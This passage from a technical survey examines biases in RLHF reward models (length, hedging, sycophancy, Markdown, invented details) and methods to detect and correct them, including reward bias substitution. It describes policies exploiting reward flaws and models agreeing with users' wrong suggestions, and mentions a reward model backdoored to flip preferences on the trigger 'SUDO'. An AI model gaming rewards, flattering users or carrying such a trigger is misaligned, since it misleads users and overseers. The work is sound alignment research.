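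All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference pairs. In a sample of 2,500 of these pairs, when only one answer was structured, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time. When only one answer used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. On the edited pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's, so the models tended to choose answers with features that people slightly disliked.

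The Skywork labels do not fully explain this. Length had about the same correlation with the training labels as with people's choices on the edited pairs, where people usually picked the shorter version. The reward models' preference for length must therefore come from something else, such as features that accompany length in the training data or the language models that the reward models started from.

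Bharadwaj and colleagues then used edited pairs for training. They took preference pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. Fine-tuning on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs, in some cases with ordinary pairs added, had the following effects, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals:

| Feature | Change in how often the models picked the edited version | Change in disagreement with people |
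|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench barely changed. Nearly all of the improvement was on jargon and vagueness. The reward models had not favoured structure or sycophancy more than people did, so training against those two features probably moved the models further from people's choices.

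### Length and hedging in newer reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used questions with known answers, so they did not need human votes. They tested four strong recent reward models and an older, much weaker one based on a model called DeBERTa. For each problem in GSM8K, the set of school mathematics questions, they had Llama 3.1 8B write a correct solution and an incorrect one, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often in both versions. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each reward model did so, before and after a correction:

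| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Short, after correction | Long, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, and when the lengths differed, it usually picked the longer one. The four newer models had the opposite bias, and their accuracy fell by 7.5 to 25 points when the correct solution was long. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length. Llama may also have introduced mistakes while expanding the solutions, in which case some of the lower scores were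 justified.

On RewardBench 2, all four newer models tended to score longer answers higher, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. These correlations compare answers to different prompts and do not hold the content fixed, so they are compatible with a penalty on added length in mathematics.

The correction in the table removes one direction from the reward model's internal activations. Let $h$ be the activations just before the layer that computes the score. Fein and colleagues find a direction $p$ for length in the same way as a persona vector, by comparing the long correct solutions with the short ones. The correction is

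$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

where $\alpha$ is usually 1. If the last layer computes $r = w^\top h + b$, the score changes by $-\alpha\,(p^\top h)(w^\top p)$. The correction therefore subtracts the amount of the feature in the answer, multiplied by the weight that the last layer gives it. It needs no retraining, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

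The researchers tested hedging by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before an answer. Across four sets of questions, hedging the correct answer made the reward models an average of 22.6 points less likely to prefer it to a plainly stated wrong one. When both versions gave the same wrong answer to a GSM8K question, Skywork Llama 8B preferred the hedged version less than 1% of the time. After the correction, it preferred the hedged version 60% of the time. The average penalty for hedging a correct answer was then within four points of zero for every model.

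Removing too much of a direction can destroy useful information. Fein and colleagues also added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured the correlation between the level each reward model favoured and whether its chosen answer was correct. For Skywork Qwen 8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with $\alpha = 1$ but fell to 0.01 with $\alpha = 1.5$. For Skywork Llama 8B, which started at 0.35, even $\alpha = 1$ reduced it to 0.13.

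### Agreement, answer order and model style

A researcher can also edit the prompt. To test sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to the question. They tested each reward model only on questions it had ranked correctly without the suggestion, so ignorance does not explain its errors. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models preferred it in 24% to 63% of cases. DeBERTa had the highest rate, with AllenAI Llama 8B close behind at 58%.

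The linear correction did not solve this problem. On GSM8K, AllenAI Llama 8B's rate of accepting wrong suggestions rose from 76% to 89%, and its rate of accepting correct suggestions on questions it had originally got wrong fell from 96% to 28%. With Skywork Qwen 8B, the correction reduced harmful agreement on another test from 36.5% to 16%, but it also reduced helpful agreement from 57% to 17%. The direction for agreement evidently also encodes information about when a user's suggestion is useful.

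Fein and colleagues also found a bias towards certain positions. When a question listed its options in a sentence, the newer models tended to do better if the correct option came first. For Skywork Llama 8B, the difference between first and last place was 24 points on GSM8K, but there was none on BigBench, a broader test. The correction reduced such differences for some models but did not remove them completely.

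Their last test looked for a preference for particular models' styles. They used ten language models to measure the probability of each of 4,800 answers, then compared each model's value with the median of the others. An answer with an unusually high probability under one model is likely to resemble that model's writing. The correlations between this relative probability and reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for some language models. The researchers did not edit the answers in this test, so some of the correlation may reflect real differences in quality. They argue that no single direction could correct such a preference because style is mixed with content and varies with the prompt.

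Edited prompts can also reveal unequal treatment of users. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changes demographic details irrelevant to the request. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the answers more helpful but increased the differences between groups, partly because the reward model's scores depended on those details.

### Searching for biases automatically

All of these tests start with a feature that a researcher thought of, but Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy have a language model propose the features. It reads several answers to a prompt and the reward model's scores for them, then suggests features that are more common in the high-scoring answers. Its instructions do not mention biases, because if they did, it might just list the well-known ones. A program tests each suggestion with edited pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges which version is better. A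 feature counts as a bias if it raises the reward model's average score even though Claude usually prefers the version without it. The language model then writes variations on the most promising suggestions, and the cycle repeats.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy ran this search on Skywork Llama 8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. Across 20 topics, they found 17 candidate biases, of which 10 passed a stricter test on new prompts. The strangest finding was a preference for three spaces between words, which emerged from questions about the assistant's political opinions. One sampled answer had contained a typo, so the language model first suggested typos, which lowered the score, and then repeated words, which lowered it further. But extra spaces between words raised the score by 0.91, and triple spaces by 0.41.

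More worryingly, the search suggested that the reward model favoured hallucinated quotations attributed to a named official on questions about plausible but made-up events. The researchers then tested a broader feature by adding specific but false details about the event. This raised the score by 2.52 on average, although Claude preferred the version with the false details only 16% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 2.52 corresponds to a 93% chance that labellers would prefer that version.

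The search covered only one reward model and used artificial prompts. In a separate test with planted biases, the search worked best when only some of the sampled answers had the feature, so it could miss a feature that is rare or nearly universal. A policy might also never learn to exploit some of these biases. For example, if the starting model almost never writes triple spaces, training has few such answers to reinforce.

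He and colleagues train a smaller language model to explain the reward model's scores. Given two answers and which one scored higher, it suggests behaviours that could account for the difference. The researchers add each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one. If both edits change the score as predicted, the explanation becomes a chosen example for DPO, and explanations that fail become rejected ones. After this training, 38–48% of explanations for new pairs passed both tests, compared with 35–38% for GPT-4o.

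From 50 pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six possible biases:

- padding
- polished or technical wording
- repeating the user's circumstances
- covering more than the user asked
- assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

In their example of the last one, the edited answer adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" to a forecast, a figure that isn't in the prompt. A reward model may therefore penalise "I'm not sure" and still favour an invented number that makes an answer look calibrated.

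They also retrained the reward model on pairs in which the rejected answer had one of these features. Its accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to such tricks, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same number of ordinary preference pairs raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement did not depend on targeting the discovered biases. The targeted pairs had a larger advantage on a second test of bias, where they raised accuracy from 69.0% to 74.5% and ordinary pairs raised it to 70.1%.

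Other methods search for individual failures or describe a reward model as a whole. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses the reward model to guide the search for its own failures. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write a scoring guide that lets an AI judge reproduce a reward model's choices. For a reward model that OpenAI had trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, the guide favoured a confident tone, accepting the user's premise, and concrete output "even if minor inaccuracies". The guide for a second reward model, trained on the preferences of experts who knew OpenAI's policies, penalised invented details. These guides are hypotheses, because they reproduce the reward models' choices but their criteria were not tested separately.

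### Sparse autoencoders inside reward models

Movva and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to differences between text embeddings, while *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to the activations of four reward models to detect edits that reverse a preference without changing the meaning of the answers. The researchers made three kinds of edit. In the first, they found the words that most affected each score and had GPT-4o paraphrase them until the preference flipped. In the second, they gave the better answer a warning that it might be harmful and the worse answer a claim that it was safe. In the third, they added "SUDO" to the prompt of a reward model deliberately trained to reverse its preferences when that word appeared.

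The next test used a small classifier to distinguish the edited pairs from the originals. For paraphrases of HH-RLHF answers, it was right 51% of the time with Skywork Llama 8B's raw activations, which is about chance, and 95% of the time with the sparse features. The raw activations also contained the information, since the autoencoder computes its features from them. But the researchers averaged the raw activations over the whole answer, while the autoencoder processed each token before the averaging, which could preserve details that would otherwise cancel out.

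The classifier may also have learned to recognise GPT-4o's wording instead of whatever reversed the preference. A fairer test would compare paraphrases that reversed the preference with paraphrases that did not. Adding a warning that an answer may be harmful also changes what the answer tells the reader, so a lower score could be reasonable.

Repairing the preferences was harder than detecting the edits. In a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model, suppressing the features that the edits activated most restored the right preference for 44% of the paraphrased HH-RLHF pairs, but reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83% to 60%. A small learned correction based on all the features kept accuracy at 83% but restored only 33% of the preferences. For the added warnings and claims of safety, the same correction restored 95%.

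These results concern known edits, and unknown biases may be harder to find this way. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also looked for undesirable sparse features that raised the reward, but their early experiments were less successful than the search with a language model.

### What dataset analysis would miss

Reward models can learn different things from the same labellers' choices, so analysing the preference data alone cannot reveal how the models differ. The three Skywork models that Fein and colleagues tested shared a training pipeline but started from different language models. They preferred a user's wrong suggestion in 24%, 31% and 43% of cases. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found related differences in values among ten open reward models and traced them to the language models they started from.

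Tests on a reward model can also find preferences that are not clear from the labels. Labellers have probably seen few answers with triple spaces, and they usually chose the shorter version in the edited pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues made. Text embeddings barely capture false details, but edited pairs can reveal a preference for them because the researcher knows which version contains them.

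A reward model's choices may be easier to describe than people's. When Sodhi and colleagues trained their method on the ordinary users' reward model, the scoring guides reached about 76% accuracy, compared with about 64% when trained on the users' original labels. They suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in individual choices. A scoring guide may therefore describe the reward model clearly but leave out much of what the users wanted.

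Dataset analysis can identify the pairs behind a preference, as Movva and colleagues did before relabelling refusals in the Arena data, while a test on the reward model shows only that the preference exists. DPO also has no separate reward model to test, so a developer can examine only the data before training the policy.

The two approaches work well together. For example, a developer could check whether the dislike of sustainability in the Community Alignment labels leads a reward model to penalise the topic even when it is relevant to the question. The test would use questions about cutting household emissions, with two versions of each answer that differ only in whether they discuss environmental effects.

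## Correcting a flagged feature, and the bias that can replace it

A developer who finds a feature that should not earn reward can correct it in the labels, in the mix of answers, inside the reward model, or in the reward during training. Correcting the labels means swapping the chosen and rejected answers in selected pairs, as Movva and colleagues did with refusals in the Arena data. Correcting the mix of answers changes what labellers compare but leaves their judgements alone. For example, a developer can balance the lengths of chosen and rejected answers, draw answers from more models, or add edited pairs in which the version with the feature loses. A correction inside the reward model changes its activations, as the linear correction for length and hedging does. A correction during training lowers the score, for example by a fixed amount per token or by the closed-form penalty on agreement.

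Corrections to the data work with any training method, including DPO, but the developer has to retrain to see their effect. Corrections to a reward model or its score take effect at once, and the developer can adjust their strength.

### A sycophancy penalty from a linear probe

Penalizing sycophancy requires a way to measure it. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, measured it from the reward model's activations. They trained a linear probe, a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, on about 400 examples to separate sycophantic answers from others.

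Some of the probe's training examples were opinion questions in which any agreement with the user counted as sycophantic. A probe trained only on these also flagged agreement with true statements. Papadatos and Freedman therefore added film reviews whose tone the user described correctly or incorrectly, and counted agreement as sycophantic only if the user was wrong. They also added open-ended questions and feedback on poems. The finished probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly.

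The corrected reward is

$$\hat R = R - \lambda S$$

where $S$ is the probe's score, positive for sycophantic answers and negative for others. Papadatos and Freedman chose $\lambda$ so that, among 32 answers about the same poem, the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the original reward.

They tested the reward with best-of-N on requests for feedback on poems, in which the user said they liked the poem, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged whether the stated opinion had made the feedback more positive. For Starling-LM, a chat model trained with RLHF, the feedback became more positive for 70% of poems when the user said they liked the poem and 7% when they said they disliked it. The difference of 63 percentage points is the positivity gap, which would be about zero for a model that ignored the user's opinion.

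With UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, the gap grew as N rose to 32 under the original reward and shrank under the corrected one. With Starling-RM, a smaller reward model, the original reward already reduced the gap, and the penalty reduced it further.

Papadatos and Freedman reported no outcome other than sycophancy, so their results do not show whether the feedback was still useful. The test poems also closely resembled part of the probe's training data, where the non-sycophantic examples were neutral comments. The penalty could therefore have reduced the gap partly by making all feedback blander.

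### Suppressing formatting features inside a reward model

A single direction in a model's activations can mix an unwanted feature with useful information. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, try to avoid this by using sparse autoencoders to remove a few narrow features. They target Markdown, the symbols that produce headings, bold text and lists.

Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers with Markdown and a copy of each with the symbols removed. They ran both versions through a reward model and used public sparse autoencoders, trained on Llama 3.1 8B, to convert its activations into features. They ranked the features by how much more active they were in the Markdown version and how little this difference varied between pairs, and kept the top ten. When the reward model scores a new answer, their method sets these ten features to zero and rebuilds the activations from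 the rest, without retraining the model.

Most of the strongest candidates were in the network's first few layers, but Sun and colleagues searched only the first ten of 32 layers because the autoencoders reconstructed later layers poorly.

They tested six reward models on RM-Bench, which varies the style of correct and wrong answers. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

| Which answer has more formatting | Original reward models | Ten features suppressed | Average difference subtracted |
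|---|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 88.1 | 83.0 | 41.7 |
| Neither | 74.2 | 73.1 | 52.1 |
| The wrong one | 46.2 | 53.5 | 60.8 |

Suppressing the features made the reward models better at rejecting well-formatted wrong answers and barely changed their accuracy on pairs with equal formatting. Accuracy fell when the correct answer had more formatting, as expected if formatting had been raising accuracy on those pairs. The correction was partial, since about 70% of the gap between the top and bottom rows remained.

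The simpler method in the last column subtracts the average difference between Markdown and plain activations from every answer. Its failure is too little evidence for Sun and colleagues' conclusion that a sparse autoencoder is necessary, because the method subtracts the same amount whether or not an answer has any formatting. Fein and colleagues' linear correction, which depends on how much of the feature an answer contains, barely reduced accuracy, although it targeted other features.

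The ten features can also carry information about content. One responded to headings and code blocks typical of software documentation. Sun and colleagues took the features they had found in a Skywork reward model and suppressed them in Tülu 3's reward model. Accuracy on well-formatted wrong answers rose from 34% to 62%, but accuracy on pairs with equal formatting fell from 74% to 63%. When they suppressed features chosen for the Tülu model itself, accuracy on pairs with equal formatting hardly changed.

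The method also worked for politeness. Adding phrases such as "glad to help" to wrong answers lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61%, and suppressing politeness features raised it to 66%. All these tests used fixed pairs of answers, but a policy trained on the corrected reward would write new ones.

### Removing one feature from the reward

Lamparth and colleagues argue that a correction can pass such tests and still lead the policy to exploit a different feature, which they call reward bias substitution. Their analysis starts with linear reliance, a measure of how much a reward depends on each feature. Let $\Phi$ be the list of features and $\tilde R$ the learned reward. The reliance is the set of weights that best predicts the reward from the features:

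$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\,\tilde R]$$

The averages run over the checking data, the prompts and answers on which the developer tests the reward. To remove feature $i$, the developer subtracts its contribution:

$$\tilde R' = \tilde R - g_i\,\phi_i$$

Suppose the fit gives 0.3 points per 100 words and 0.5 points for a confident tone, and the correction subtracts 0.3 points per 100 words. A second fit on the same data would give exactly zero for length and still 0.5 for confidence, so the correction appears to have removed the reward for length and changed nothing else.

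A length correction that works on the checking data may not work on the answers that a trained policy writes. If the reward rises with length up to 300 words and then flattens, and the checking data contain only answers shorter than that, the correction keeps subtracting 0.3 points per 100 words after the original reward has stopped rising. The corrected reward therefore penalises extra length beyond 300 words.

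A second problem arises even if the reward is linear. Features are correlated in the starting model's answers, so changing the reward for one also changes how often the others appear.

### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They ask whether true quality has changed, and whether any unintended feature other than the target has changed:

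| True quality | Other unintended features unchanged | Another unintended feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can happen because the developer subtracted too much, or because the feature carried useful information, as length does when it reflects a complete explanation. To tell which, Lamparth and colleagues suggest applying only part of the correction. If a smaller correction produces better answers than no correction, the developer had subtracted too much.

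The outcome can also depend on the checking data. In one simulation, Lamparth and colleagues changed only the average value of the length-like feature in that data. This moved the estimated reliance from 1.0 to −1.4 and changed the outcome from harmful substitution to contaminated success. A length correction may therefore have different effects when fitted to human labels than when fitted to AI labels.

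### Why checking data cannot tell the outcomes apart

The central theorem is that no score computed on the checking data can distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. The proof constructs four situations that are identical on that data but have different outcomes.

A reward might give one point for each standard deviation of length, confidence and accuracy, even though the developer meant to reward only accuracy. If the developer removes length, the reward still includes confidence as well as accuracy.

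Under the original reward, training makes answers longer and also increases whatever tends to accompany length in the starting model's answers. If the features follow a normal distribution there and β = 1, the reward for length raises length by one standard deviation and raises each other feature by its correlation with length. Removing length from the reward undoes all of these changes. The result depends on the starting model:

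| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, longer answers from the starting model are less confident and more accurate. Once training stops rewarding length, answers become more confident and less accurate, even though the reward for confidence has not changed.

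The checking data, both versions of the reward and the true quality of every answer are identical in all four rows. Any score calculated from them is therefore the same in every row, even if the developer knows the true quality. Adding more questions or features to the benchmark would not change this, because the rows differ only in the starting model.

The original proof uses a positive correlation between length and confidence, so confidence falls in its examples of contaminated success and substitution. The definitions, oddly, count any change in another unintended feature, whether it rises or falls. For example, Bhalla and colleagues found that suppressing bold text usually made tables and emoji rarer too. A developer who wanted plainer answers would welcome that, but it would count as contaminated success if all three features were unintended and quality improved.

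### What the theorem assumes

The theorem shows that four such starting models can exist, not that all four outcomes are common. The normal distributions only simplify the calculation. The result depends on the checking data not coming from the starting model, because a score computed without the starting model cannot reflect differences between starting models. This limits benchmarks such as RewardBench 2, which give a reward model a single score for all uses. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

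If the developer draws the checking answers from the starting model and knows β, the theorem no longer applies. They can weight each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, as in the formula for the best policy, to estimate the effect of training on either reward. This estimate is unreliable when the trained policy favours answers that the starting model rarely writes, since the sample will contain few of them.

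Tests based on rankings also miss changes in the size of score differences. A correction that halves every difference leaves all rankings unchanged, but training on the corrected scores has the same effect as doubling β. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how widely the scores vary before and after a correction.

For DPO, the implicit reward is treated as the learned reward. The theorem covers corrections applied directly to that reward, provided that shifting it equally for every answer to a prompt does not affect the benchmark. The theorem does not formally cover methods that change DPO's loss or data, such as the length penalty from Park and colleagues, but comparing the two trained policies can still show the outcome.

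A companion theorem states that this comparison is always enough to identify the outcome. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, because the outcomes are defined by the changes the comparison measures. It assumes that the developer can measure true quality and has listed every unintended feature that matters, and neither is likely in practice.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

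To see whether substitution happens in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that favours answers scoring above the average for their prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model supplied the reward, from which they subtracted $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens. They used penalties of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each:

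| | No penalty | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

TriviaQA is a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success. Training without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the starting model's level, which means the penalty caused the changes.

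These results meet the definition of harmful substitution, but they do not show that the reward model's preference for confidence was responsible. Hedges take up words, so the length penalty may have removed them directly. Shorter answers also leave less room to work towards a fact before stating it, which could lower accuracy on TriviaQA without affecting MMLU, where the model only has to pick an option. Repeating the training with both the length penalty and a correction for confidence could test this. If accuracy stayed low, the reward for confidence would probably not be the cause.

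The experiment also covers only one small policy and one reward model. The penalty was a fixed amount chosen in advance, not the estimated reliance that the theory uses.

### Length and sycophancy

A length penalty might also encourage sycophancy, since challenging a user can take more words than agreeing. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Answers that an AI judge classified as endorsing the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. When the researchers asked the models separately for a yes-or-no verdict, the verdicts were not reliably related to length.

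This association makes substitution possible but does not show that it occurs. In the GRPO experiment, the length penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave in to users. The risk may be greater for requests for personal advice, where the association appeared, but the researchers did not train a model on them.

### Published remedies under a stricter test

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published corrections with best-of-N, using five reward models. One of them, the length correction by Huang and colleagues, reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037, so it appears to have worked almost completely.

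That figure pools answers to different prompts, whereas best-of-N and reinforcement learning compare answers to the same prompt. When answers to the same prompt were compared after the correction, the four newer reward models favoured shorter ones, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their original length bias. On GSM8K, all five reward models favoured longer answers after the correction, and the four newer ones had a stronger length bias than before.

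The effects on answer quality were mixed. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell with two reward models and rose with two others, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points with one. The second correction was the linear one from a paper by Fein and colleagues, including Lamparth. It improved the selected answers with four of the five reward models.

They surveyed 30 published works on correcting preference training, and none had enough evidence to establish a clean success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, counting the new tests of the two corrections above. Another 12 measured the quality of the policy's answers and found an improvement, but did not report enough about other unintended features. The remaining 13 did not measure the quality of the policy's answers.

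The survey does not show that these remedies failed. The twelve with better answers may have introduced no new bias, and a remedy that does introduce one can still be worth using. Most developers would probably accept a length correction that improves accuracy and slightly increases the use of lists.

### Checking a correction in practice

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on answers selected with the corrected reward or written by a model trained with it, using at least two starting models from different families. The developer should report the change in quality and, at a minimum, the changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. A broader check would also cover formatting and any features an automated search had flagged.

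This takes fairly little compute with best-of-N. With 500 prompts, two starting models and 16 answers per prompt, the developer needs to generate 16,000 answers. Both versions of the reward can score the same answers, which leaves at most 2,000 winners to evaluate. Partial corrections require only new scores and an evaluation of any new winners. Reinforcement learning takes much more compute, because two starting models, two rewards and four repetitions require 16 training runs.

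But best-of-N may not show the effects of training. It can only select from answers the starting model already writes, and choosing among 16 samples does not shift the output far from what that model usually produces. Sharma and colleagues found that best-of-N with the Claude 2 reward model reduced some forms of sycophancy that increased during reinforcement learning. A correction that passes the best-of-N test therefore still needs at least one training run.

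Measuring the quality of answers may take more work than generating them. Lamparth and colleagues advise using a judge that does not share the reward's criteria, since a judge with the same biases would give high scores to answers that exploit them. Questions with known answers can be used to check accuracy independently, but advice and creative writing need human evaluators, who may also prefer confident or agreeable answers.

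Tracking many features also produces false alarms. If a developer tests 20 features at the usual 5% significance level, on average one will appear to change by chance even if the correction affected none of them. Lamparth and colleagues accept this because they would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a substitution. Noise can also hide real changes. Their method treats any change within the margin of error as no change, so an imprecise measure of confidence makes it easier to declare a clean success. To prevent this, a developer would have to decide in advance how large a change in confidence matters and evaluate enough answers to detect it.
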